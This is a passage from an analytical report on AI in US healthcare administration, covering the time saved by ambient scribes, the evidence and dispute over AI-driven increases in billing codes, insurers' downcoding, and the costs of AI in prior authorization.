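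Results from single hospitals vary more. In one emergency department, AI scribes cut documentation during the shift by 73 seconds per patient, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. That saves 24 minutes per shift if the doctor uses the scribe for all 20 patients. Jefferson Health reduced after-hours work by up to 16.6%, which is the best result rather than the average, according to Bruce (2026) in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*. At Rush, a Chicago health system, the vendor Suki's product cut note time by 4%, according to a report by the research firm KLAS described in Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*.

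Evaluations in other countries have measured the consultation itself, which matters more for how many patients clinicians can see. In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations (Tan and Heng, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and clinicians spent more of the visit looking at the patient. Total time per patient, including preparation and notes, went from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

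Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 45 people in England but did not measure time saved. They cite another British study, across hospitals, general practices and mental health services, in which consultations shortened from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. At that rate, a clinic could see one more patient for about every dozen consultations. In a tax-funded system, this would shorten waits unless the clinic reduced its staff.

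Spain's Quirónsalud hospital group found no such gain with a scribe it built. Its clinicians used the tool in 2.3 million of 11.6 million outpatient visits between September 2024 and December 2025. Visits averaged 15.01 minutes with the scribe and 14.65 without it (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*). The gap narrowed over time, and visits with the scribe were shorter in seven of the 16 months. Clinicians decided when to use the tool, so they may have chosen it for more complicated patients, which would make it look slower than it is.

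### Why Kaiser Permanente's figure is so much smaller

Doctors at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California saved 15,791 hours of documentation in the first year or so of using AI scribes, according to AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025). Kaiser Permanente reports that 7,260 physicians used the scribe between October 2023 and December 2024, which works out to 2.2 hours per physician over 15 months, or about 1.7 hours a year. By comparison, the savings in the five-centre study would come to about 49 hours a year for a clinician who sees patients eight hours a day, four days a week, 46 weeks a year.

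Most of the gap comes from how often doctors used the scribe. Kaiser's physicians used it in 2,576,627 visits, an average of 355 each, or about 284 a year. A doctor who saw 16 patients on each of those 184 clinic days would have 2,944 visits a year, about ten times as many. More than half of Kaiser's users used the scribe in fewer than 100 visits, and their near-zero savings pull down the average. But even if the 3,447 physicians who used it in 100 visits or more had saved all the hours, each would have saved only 4.6 hours over the period.

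The saving per visit was also smaller. Kaiser's total works out at 22 seconds per recorded visit. At that rate, a physician who used the scribe for all 2,944 visits in a year would save about 18 hours, still well short of 49. One likely reason is that Kaiser's doctors had less note-writing to cut. In what appears to be Kaiser's earlier pilot, note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users, according to *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*. Clinicians in the five-centre study spent about 10 minutes per visit on documentation, assuming they saw 16 patients in eight hours.

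The two-hour figure is therefore a fair average for everyone who tried the tool during a rollout, but a poor estimate of the time a regular user saves. Frequent users at Kaiser saved two and a half times as much time per note as occasional users, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*.

### What the saved minutes are worth

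Suppose a clinic pays $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, for each doctor's scribe, and a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. The table applies the measured savings to the same 184 clinic days a year. The Kaiser row uses the rollout average.

| Evidence | Hours saved a year | Value at $150 an hour | Value minus subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, all adopters (total record time) | 41 | $6,160 | $2,560 |
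| Rotenstein and colleagues, use in at least half of visits (total record time) | 65 | $9,800 | $6,200 |
| Afshar and Baumann (time in notes) | 63 | $9,380 | $5,780 |
| Kaiser Permanente, all users (documentation time) | 1.7 | $260 | –$3,340 |

Although the scribe pays for itself on paper if the doctor uses it regularly, a clinic whose doctor earns a fixed salary and sees the same patients as before spends an extra $3,600. She may finish her notes sooner or give her patients more attention, but neither lowers the clinic's spending.

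The clinic could save money if the freed time let it employ fewer doctors. If the scribe saves each doctor 41 hours a year, about 36 doctors would have to use it to free the 1,472 patient hours that one doctor works in a year. A large group might then leave one post empty when a doctor retires. But it would have to combine 13 minutes a day from 36 separate schedules, and a paediatrician couldn't use the saved time to treat a cardiologist's patients.

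The clinic could instead fit in more visits. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 23 a year, which at $132 for a level 4 visit would bring in about $3,000, less than the assumed subscription. Rotenstein and colleagues used Medicare's prices to estimate the added revenue from office visits at $167 a month per adopter. That is below $200, the low end of the price range in Becker's, but the researchers call their estimate conservative, and heavy users should gain more. Some of the added revenue may come from visits billed at higher levels. Under fee-for-service, each extra visit also adds to the insurer's spending.

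Replacing human scribes saves cash more directly. Before AI, some clinics paid people to attend visits or listen remotely and write the notes. Afshar and Baumann report that at Wisconsin, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,500 for each practitioner who stopped using one. At ordinary market prices, AI scribes for the 556 practitioners who now have them would cost $1.3 million to $4.0 million a year, so the health system is probably saving money overall if the $4.4 million is an annual figure. It has planned a $2 million budget cut based on these savings.

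Only hospitals that already paid for scribes can save this way. Human scribes cut documentation time by 36% in two academic emergency departments, according to a study by Hess and colleagues that *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises. AI does similar work for a fraction of the price. Wright and colleagues found that Vanderbilt, which gave the AI tool to all its clinicians, covered about 40% of the cost by ending contracts for remote scribes and using fewer scribes in person. The rest was new spending, which the hospital accepted in the hope of reducing burnout and keeping its staff.

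At hospitals with no human scribes to replace, the best financial argument for AI scribes is that they may keep doctors from quitting. Recruiting a doctor is expensive, so preventing one resignation could save enough to cover many subscriptions. In the Wisconsin trial, 35% of practitioners reported high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56% without it. At the Cleveland Clinic, 60% of users agreed that the tool made them more likely to stay in practice, but a survey answer is weaker evidence than a fall in resignations. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's task force on AI concluded that scribes probably reduce burnout but that their financial effect is unclear (*Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies*).

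### Claims departments, call centres and billing offices

Insurers and billing offices should find it easier than clinics to cut costs with the time AI saves. A claims department employs many people who do similar work, so the minutes each clerk saves can add up to whole jobs. If 100 clerks each handle 50 claims a day and software raises that to 60, the department needs only 84 clerks for the same work, and it can reach that number by not replacing people who leave. A call centre can do the same when software answers routine coverage questions or writes the summary after each call, as long as members do not ring back because the first answer was wrong.

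When an insurer announces savings from AI, the figure may be a target for next year rather than a result. It may also include savings from closing offices or moving work abroad at the same time. Outsiders usually check such claims with the administrative cost ratio, which is an insurer's administrative spending divided by its revenue, but this ratio can fall even when the insurer saves nothing. According to AHIP, general administration and cost containment take 6.5% of a premium. If the premium rises by 5% and the insurer spends the same amount on administration, the ratio drops to 6.2%. The ratio also changes when an insurer sells a business or gains members in Medicare Advantage, where revenue per person is high.

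Administrative spending per member is a better measure because higher premiums do not change it. For fully insured plans, a 10% cut from the Brown University median of $599 would save about $60 per person a year. To credit AI with that saving, an analyst would need to know what the insurer spent on software, whether it moved work to outside contractors, and whether spending fell at similar insurers that adopted AI later.

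Older forms of automation also make it harder to tell how much AI saves. The CAQH Index, a yearly survey by a nonprofit that works on administrative standards, compares the cost of handling a transaction by phone, fax or post with the cost of handling it electronically. Much of that difference can be saved without AI. Suppose a clerk spends $10 worth of time phoning an insurer to ask whether a patient is covered. An AI agent that makes the call for $2 saves $8, but a standard electronic message might get the same answer for a few cents. AI adds more for tasks that a standard message can't handle, such as reading a long medical record or a letter explaining why an insurer refused to pay.

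When billing work gets cheaper, hospitals may also do more of it. If software cuts the cost of appealing a denied claim from $40 to $20, a hospital that used to write off denials worth less than $40 can now profitably appeal those worth $25 or $30, if it expects to win. Its total spending on appeals may not fall, even though each one costs less, and the insurer has to pay to answer each appeal.

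## Does AI in billing raise what insurers pay?

AI in billing probably raises what insurers pay, although nobody has measured by how much. Some hospitals now record far more complications than they did in 2022 without giving much more treatment, and doctors at one university health system billed slightly more per visit once they had an AI scribe. Insurers call this upcoding, which means billing for more complexity than the case supports. Hospitals and software vendors say the new records are more accurate. Both sides could be partly right, because more accurate records can also lead to higher bills.

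### How a fuller record becomes a larger bill

Since 2021, the billing level of an office visit has depended mainly on how complicated the doctor's decisions were or how much time the visit took. Suppose a man with diabetes and high blood pressure comes in to discuss his blood sugar. The doctor also asks about his blood pressure tablets and decides to keep the dose the same. If she types the note from memory that evening, she may record only the diabetes and bill level 3. An AI scribe's draft covers both illnesses and both decisions, which can justify level 4. Some scribes also suggest the billing code. At level 4, the insurer pays $132 instead of $92 for the same visit.

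For hospital stays, the more important tool is software that reviews the patient's chart before the bill goes out. It reads the notes, laboratory results and past problems, and proposes secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay. Suppose a patient has bowel surgery and a blood test shows too much acid for a day. The surgeon corrects it with fluids but doesn't mention it in the notes. The software finds the result, a coder asks the surgeon to confirm the diagnosis, and the stay moves to a better-paid DRG. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, argues that AI is well suited to finding such diagnoses because they "may be derived from single laboratory values".

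A correct diagnosis can raise the insurer's payment by more than it raises the hospital's costs. Suppose that out of 100 women giving birth, four have anaemia serious enough to be recorded. Each case costs the hospital an extra $2,000, which the insurer covers. Software then finds eight more women with mild anaemia who need only iron tablets and monitoring, at $100 each. All 12 diagnoses are correct. The insurer's extra payments rise from $8,000 to $24,000, while the hospital's extra costs rise from $8,000 to $8,800. An extra payment of about $733 per case would now match the hospital's extra costs, but the hospital keeps the $15,200 difference until the insurer negotiates a lower price.

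In Medicare Advantage, the extra money from fuller records goes first to the insurer, and the clinic shares in it only if its contract with the plan provides for it. *Policy brief* cites a cancer practice in Texas where AI scribes raised recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Medicare already reduces its payments to plans to offset this kind of growth, and it can reduce them further, but taxpayers bear the cost until it does.

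### What the Blue Cross insurers found

The most widely quoted estimates come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies cover about one in three Americans, and its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed privately insured hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 in plans with about 62 million members. They included only conditions that hospitals can bill at more than one grade of severity, and called a stay complex if the hospital billed a grade meant for patients with complications or other illnesses. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The researchers attribute about a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care.

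To isolate the effect of coding, they compared the actual cost of stays in the last year of data with what those stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since the first year. This removes the effect of price increases but does not separate fuller coding from sicker patients, because both raise the share of complex stays. The evidence that care stayed the same comes from one condition, anaemia after heavy bleeding in childbirth.

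Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their use of this diagnosis had grown. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew quickly, it rose from 4.0% of births in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. For every 1,000 births, that is 83 more diagnoses but only four more transfusions. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2% of births, and transfusions stayed at 1.1%.

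One Blue Cross insurer then audited births at a hospital system with one of the country's steepest increases in complex coding. The system had recorded the anaemia in 2.9% of births in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The insurer's reviewers, who worked with an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of births in 2024 involved the condition. The audit is the study's most direct evidence of wrong codes, but it covers one extreme hospital system and relies on the insurer's own reviewers, and the insurer did not publish how many charts they read.

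The association has since published several dollar figures, which are easy to confuse.

| Published | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $22 million | Postpartum anaemia codes alone |
| March 2026 | $663 million | Inpatient spending that "may be tied to" AI coding |
| March 2026 | At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient spending that "may be tied to" AI coding |
| September 2026 | $942 million | Extra inpatient spending by Blue Cross companies in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

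Wennberg and colleagues give the $22 million for the whole three-year study, while the association's own article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives it for one year. The two larger March figures appear in a press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*. The study covers only inpatient stays, so it doesn't support the larger of the two, which is for outpatient care. Others who repeated the numbers dropped the cautious "may be tied to". For example, HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), from an association of hospital finance managers, reported that AI coding "drove $2.3 billion in increased spending".

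Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of the $942 million in the September estimate. Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that among people having major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded excess acid rose by 33%. Patients with an anaemia diagnosis did not receive more transfusions. Luke Chalker, an executive at the association, concluded that AI "is identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

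The $942 million comes to less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people Blue Cross companies cover, or under $20 for a family of four. If inpatient care makes up half of the hospital spending in the average family premium, the March study's estimate of 1.8% of inpatient spending comes to about $100 a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the later one counts a narrower set of cases. Both amounts are small compared with the $1,350 rise in the average family premium in 2026. Still, the consultancy PwC names AI as one of five potential drivers of a rise of up to 9% in health costs in 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

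### How much of the increase is due to AI?

A claim shows which codes a hospital billed but not whether a person or a program chose them. To find hospitals that used AI, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association looked for public announcements by hospitals or vendors. An announcement does not prove that a maternity ward was using the software in a given month, and a hospital that bought the same software without announcing it would appear not to have it. Digital Health Insights points out that the association's study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any.

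In the study's main comparison, Wennberg and colleagues selected the 10% of hospitals where complex stays had grown the most, regardless of whether they used AI. At those hospitals, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in three years, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. Some of that gap was inevitable because the hospitals were selected for their growth. The association describes one hospital whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. That is the right kind of comparison, but a single hospital's rating could have risen for other reasons.

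The timing of the increase only partly fits AI as a cause. At the fast-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays had already reached 50.3% by early 2023, when few hospitals used generative AI. About a quarter of the three-year increase had therefore happened before AI could have contributed much. Hospitals were already coding more severe illness years earlier. Wennberg and colleagues cite a federal watchdog's finding that Medicare stays shifted towards higher severity between 2014 and 2019. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites a multistate estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019.

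AI use was also much more common among hospitals than sharp increases in coding. Nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI in a 2024 federal survey, and 45% of respondents in a survey of 43 non-profit health systems were testing or using software that assigns codes by itself. If the software raised codes sharply wherever hospitals installed it, more than one hospital in ten should have had sharp increases. The hospitals without them may have been using different tools, or using the same ones more cautiously.

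AI could still be responsible for many of the steepest increases. Coding software lets a hospital apply a new rule to every chart at once, which could cause a sudden jump in one diagnosis at a few hospitals. A new coding manager, an outside consultant or more careful measurement of blood loss could also cause one. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know when each hospital started using each tool, and compare the change in its codes with the change at similar hospitals that had not yet started using it.

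Insurers paid for the Blue Cross research and have a financial interest in its conclusion. The association's members negotiate prices with the hospitals it criticises, and Blue Health Intelligence operates under the association's licence. The counts shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the analysis. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, was more careful than its headlines, telling reporters that there "may be an element of correct coding there" but that upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

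### What happens to bills for office visits

Evidence about office visits is better, because researchers can compare doctors with and without an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than the trend among their colleagues would predict. At Medicare's 2025 prices, that is worth $3,044 a year per physician. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, so the same RVUs would cost them more.

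Adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. According to UCSF, their RVUs rose by 5.8% and their visits by 2.8%. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, which may mean more care. The other half, about $1,500 a year per physician, came from billing more for each visit. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether this increase reflected extra services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

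Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims, which suggests that the codes passed the insurers' usual checks. But insurers rarely read the clinical note for an office visit before they pay, and the data end before some insurers began lowering codes automatically.

Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues, although billing in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The researchers adjusted for the illnesses recorded for each patient over the previous year. Since scribes can add illnesses to the record, this adjustment could hide part of their effect on billing.

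Trilliant Health, a healthcare data company, looked at six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of high-intensity visits (levels 4 and 5) rose by 7 to 12 percentage points among established patients and by 12 to 20 points among new patients. At one system, 80% of new patients' visits were high-intensity by 2024.

It is unclear whether AI caused these increases. Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the period came before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021, when doctors no longer had to document as much of the patient's history and examination. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of established patients' visits to doctors' offices nationwide billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is for only one level, so the six systems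 may not have been far from the national trend. Among established patients, the high-intensity share kept rising in every disease category between 2021 and 2024, after the new rules took effect, but doctors may still have been adjusting to them.

Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, suspects that doctors used to bill too little and that the software follows the rules more consistently. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, she acknowledges that there is no hard evidence either way and that hospitals are generally Trilliant's main customers. Trilliant also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument is weak because hospitals all have the same reason to bill more and vendors compete to help them, so codes could drift upwards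 everywhere without anyone conspiring or intending fraud.

Vendors advertise much larger gains than the UCSF researchers measured. One promises that its scribe will bring in about $13,000 a year per clinician, which HLTH (2026) calls "recovered revenue". At Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, RVUs for the doctor's own work rose by 3.5% to 6% per visit, according to figures from the vendor Abridge in Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*. Wennberg and colleagues report that a seller of chart-review software promises hospitals a five-to-one return. If that is true, insurers, patients or taxpayers pay about five dollars more for every dollar a hospital spends on the software. Vendors have reason to publicise their best customers, so these figures are better evidence of why hospitals buy the tools than of the tools' average effect.

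People in the industry seem to agree in private that billing has risen. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on AI in billing and prior authorization, where senior people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies could speak without having their remarks attributed to them. PHTI's summary, *Administrative AI* (2026), concludes that providers' use of AI "is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending". Insurers described an immediate jump when providers switched the tools on. PHTI's Caroline Pearson told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers had all privately called it "quite clear" that scribes increase coding intensity.

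This agreement is more persuasive than either side's public statements because providers have little to gain by admitting it, but it is still testimony from invited participants. PHTI notes that delays in claims data hide the full effect, and the workshop could not establish how many of the extra codes were accurate.

None of these studies measures total spending on patients whose doctors use AI. If a fuller note leads a doctor to treat high blood pressure sooner, the patient might avoid a hospital stay that costs far more than the higher-level visit. If it leads to more tests, total spending could rise by more than the increase in the visit's bill. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, is using nationwide data on publicly and privately insured patients to study how visits, diagnoses, high-intensity billing and total spending change after clinicians adopt scribes.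 Her grant, listed in NIHCM's *Policy Research Grants*, runs through December 2026. The study will separate spending due to extra visits from spending due to higher codes, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

### Are the added diagnoses accurate?

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and coding, the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' assertions "unsubstantiated". It argues that the population is ageing, chronic disease is becoming more common, and hospitals now treat many simpler cases without admitting the patient. It also cites revised coding guidelines and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly.

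The move to outpatient care could raise the share of complex stays even if nobody codes differently. If a hospital has 100 inpatient stays, 40 of them complex, and 20 of the simple ones become day surgery, the complex share rises from 40% to 50% (40 of 80). Researchers could check this by counting complex stays per 1,000 members instead of as a share of all stays. If that count also rises, the move to outpatient care does not fully explain the increase.

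This argument does not apply to births, because nearly all of them still take place in hospital. An ageing population cannot explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled at some maternity wards and barely changed at others. The association also cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, but fuller coding raises that index too.

Shawn Stack of HFMA makes a stronger objection to the anaemia findings. He says doctors treat many cases with iron, other medicines or observation, so "the absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis". He is right that counting transfusions cannot show which diagnoses are false, but the audit tested the diagnoses themselves, and most failed. Hospitals also receive more for complex stays because those patients are supposed to need more resources, so mild cases that need only iron tablets do not justify the same extra payment as severe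 ones.

Software vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Busy doctors do leave out long-standing illnesses and understate how hard their decisions were, and hospitals used prompts in electronic records to remind them long before AI scribes arrived. The Blue Cross data give this explanation some support. The hospitals where anaemia codes grew fastest initially recorded the condition in 4.0% of births, about half the rate elsewhere, so some had probably been missing cases.

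Catching up to the other hospitals would explain a rise to about 8%, but the fast-growing hospitals reached 12.3%. By that rough measure, catching up accounts for about half of their increase. For complex stays in general, the fastest-growing hospitals also began below the others and finished above them. The other hospitals might be failing to record some cases too, so the rest of the increase may also reflect real cases.

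Nobody has a reliable count of false codes that could settle the question. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026), a study of Medicare Advantage, notes that researchers have no data labelling individual cases of upcoding. In a fair test, clinicians would read a random sample of charts from hospitals with and without AI, without knowing which hospitals used it. For office visits, they could also compare the bill with the scribe's record of the conversation. Trilliant suggests this would make AI-assisted billing easier to audit than older methods.

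Hospitals also accuse insurers of doing the same thing on a larger scale. The American Hospital Association says insurers "want it both ways," portraying members as sicker when the government pays the insurers and healthier when the insurers pay hospitals. Some Medicare Advantage insurers have searched members' records or sent staff to their homes to find diagnoses that raise what Medicare pays the insurers. The association cites a 2025 report by Medicare's independent advisers, who found that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations about its coding.

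The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not show that the insurers' evidence is wrong. If anything, insurers' experience in Medicare Advantage supports the view that coding intensity rises when recording more diagnoses brings in more money. Taxpayers cover most of the overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, while employers and workers pay for higher hospital bills in private insurance.

### How insurers respond

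Insurers have begun to use their own software to lower codes, a practice known as downcoding. *Policy brief* reports that from October 2025, Cigna automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, and that Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, applied similar reviews. Other insurers compare a doctor's visit levels with those of colleagues who have similar patients and flag the outliers. Insurers can also audit past claims and ask for money back, or offer a lower price for every visit when the contract comes up for renewal.

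Downcoding works quickly, but it can also reduce payment for claims that were coded correctly. The American Hospital Association objects that some insurers lower codes without reading the medical record, leaving doctors to appeal for the full amount. At the prices above, a lowered code costs a clinic $40 per visit, so an appeal that takes $30 of staff time and succeeds half the time loses money on average, even when the original code was right. Using AI to write appeals more cheaply would make them worth filing, as it does for denied claims.

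Political resistance has limited the practice. PHTI reports that several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew such policies after doctors opposed them and state regulators scrutinized them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash says that insurers have the tools to fight upcoding, and that if they don't, they may pass the higher spending on to consumers and taxpayers.

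Across-the-board cuts also lower payments to practices that never used AI. Suppose two clinics each see 100 similar patients and bill half the visits at level 3, worth 2.8 RVUs, and half at level 4, worth 4. The insurer pays $33 per RVU. Clinic A buys an AI scribe and now bills 60 visits at level 4. The insurer then cuts the price per RVU for both clinics until its total spending returns to its original level.

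| Stage | Price per RVU | Clinic A receives | Clinic B receives | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clinic uses AI | $33.00 | $11,220 | $11,220 | $22,440 |
| Clinic A adopts AI | $33.00 | $11,616 | $11,220 | $22,836 |
| Insurer cuts the price | $32.43 | $11,415 | $11,025 | $22,440 |
| Clinic B adopts AI and the insurer cuts the price again | $31.88 | $11,220 | $11,220 | $22,440 |

After the first cut, Clinic B loses about $195 even though its patients, care and bills haven't changed. Its best response is to buy a scribe too. In the end, the insurer pays both clinics what it did at the start, but each clinic now also pays for AI, and the insurer may be paying for software to check their claims. If either clinic stopped using its scribe, it would again be paid less than the other for the same work.

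The clinics with the least money are likely to fall behind. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that providers without these tools are more often small, rural or independent. Large hospital systems have the staff to install the software, adjust it to each insurer's rules and appeal when an insurer lowers a code. They can also refuse a price cut more easily, because an insurer needs them in its network.

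HFMA reports that Neprash calls this contest the "AI coding wars". Even when neither side wins, hospitals and insurers both have to recover the cost of their software through the prices they charge. Patients can also lose money directly. A person who owes 20% of each bill pays $8 more when a $92 visit is billed at $132. Neprash also warns that a scribe's fuller note could cause a free preventive check-up to be billed as a visit for a medical problem, and the patient might not find out until the bill arrives.

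Patients could still benefit from better records. A complete list of illnesses can help the next doctor avoid a harmful prescription or notice an untreated condition. PHTI suggests that accurate codes could also direct more money to the clinics with the sickest patients, which may be underpaid when fee schedules are based on incomplete notes. Most participants in its workshop favoured lowering the price of medical services to offset the growth in coding. A well-designed price cut could let insurers pay for accurate records without paying more in total, though small practices would need protection from cuts meant for AI users.

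## Can AI stop unnecessary or fraudulent spending without blocking needed care?

AI can help insurers deny payment for care more often, but nobody has shown that it can reliably distinguish unnecessary care from care that patients need. The newest evidence comes from WISeR, a federal test in which technology companies review requests for certain procedures in traditional Medicare. Use of those procedures fell by 15% to 20% in the first six months, but researchers do not yet know how much of the decline was in wasteful care. AI can also help investigators choose which bills to check for fraud, though most of the bills it flags may turn out to be legitimate.

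### From a doctor's order to an appeal

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI for a man with back pain, and his insurer requires prior authorization. The clinic's staff look up the insurer's criteria, which might include six weeks of physiotherapy, and send a request with his medical records. AI can find the criteria, fill in the form and draft the explanation of why he needs the scan. The insurer's software sorts requests by difficulty and compares his records with the criteria. It may approve a simple request at once and pass a doubtful one to a nurse or doctor.

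If the insurer refuses, the clinic can send more records, ask to speak to one of the insurer's doctors, or appeal. AI can draft the appeal in seconds, and the insurer can use its own AI to summarise the new evidence. If the insurer still refuses, the patient can usually ask for an outside review. Meanwhile he waits, pays for the scan himself or goes without it.

Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that 84% of the 93 large health insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for some operational purpose. Insurers say they do not use AI to deny authorization requests, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

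Insurers rarely agree on which services need approval. Four large US insurers together require authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes, according to PHTI. Clinics and insurers have automated only 40% of authorization transactions and handle most of the rest by phone or fax.

### What authorization costs and saves

Each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the clinic or hospital $20 to $30, according to estimates that PHTI cites. If the insurer asks for more records and the clinic resubmits the request, both pay again. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million authorization decisions in 2024. If each took one round, they cost insurers and providers a combined $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion.

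Insurers accept this cost because authorization reduces spending on care. The best evidence is about drugs. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied low-income people whom Medicare had randomly assigned to default drug plans. The plans differed in which drugs required authorization. The requirement cut use of a drug by about 27%. About half of the people it deterred switched to a related drug, and the other half took nothing. Drug spending fell by $96 per person a year, while the paperwork cost about $10. Some of the people who took nothing may have needed the drug, so the saving doesn't prove that the spending was wasteful.

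Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, estimated in 2023 what private insurance would cost if insurers stopped requiring authorization. PHTI cites the two studies as evidence that authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. For the part of the average family premium that pays for care, 5% is about $1,200 a year. But insurers have required authorization for decades, so premiums already reflect this saving. To lower them further, AI would have to make reviews cheaper or catch unnecessary care that current reviews miss.

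Prior authorization does not save money on every treatment. A study presented to orthopaedic surgeons in 2026 found that it delayed surgery for degenerative spine disease and prolonged patients' pain without saving the payer money, according to FORE's *Study Finds Prior Authorization Delays Elective Spine Surgery Without Cutting Costs*. Surgeons have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because an insurer that eventually approves almost every operation pays for the reviews as well as the surgery.

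### Why cheaper reviews can raise the total cost

If AI halves the two sides' combined cost per round from $70 to $35, but the average request then takes two rounds instead of one, they save nothing. Participants in PHTI's workshop had already seen "bot wars", in which the two sides' software sends automated questions and answers back and forth, and one provider complained that bots "don't get tired of asking questions".

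Cheaper reviews also give insurers a reason to require more of them. If a scan costs $2,000 and a review costs the insurer $45, reviews save the insurer money when they prevent more than one scan in 44. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $10, they need to prevent only slightly more than one in 200. The insurer could then profitably require authorization for a scan that almost every patient needs. The clinic's paperwork and the patients' delays would not appear in the insurer's accounts. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* warns that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process", and adds that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are.

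A clinic whose AI writes more persuasive requests to insurers will win more approvals. Suppose AI saves $35 on each of 1,000 requests for a $1,000 scan, or $35,000 in all. If the insurer approves 40 more scans because the requests are better written, it spends an extra $40,000. Some of those patients will have needed the scan, so the extra spending may be worthwhile, but it exceeds the savings by $5,000.

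PHTI concludes that AI may reduce what individual organisations spend on authorization but has not reduced system-wide costs. It draws partly on *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, a January 2026 *Health Affairs* paper by Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues. Insurers and vendors report that AI speeds up steps in the process, but there is no evidence yet that the average claim costs less to handle once the price of the AI is included.

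### Approval during the visit

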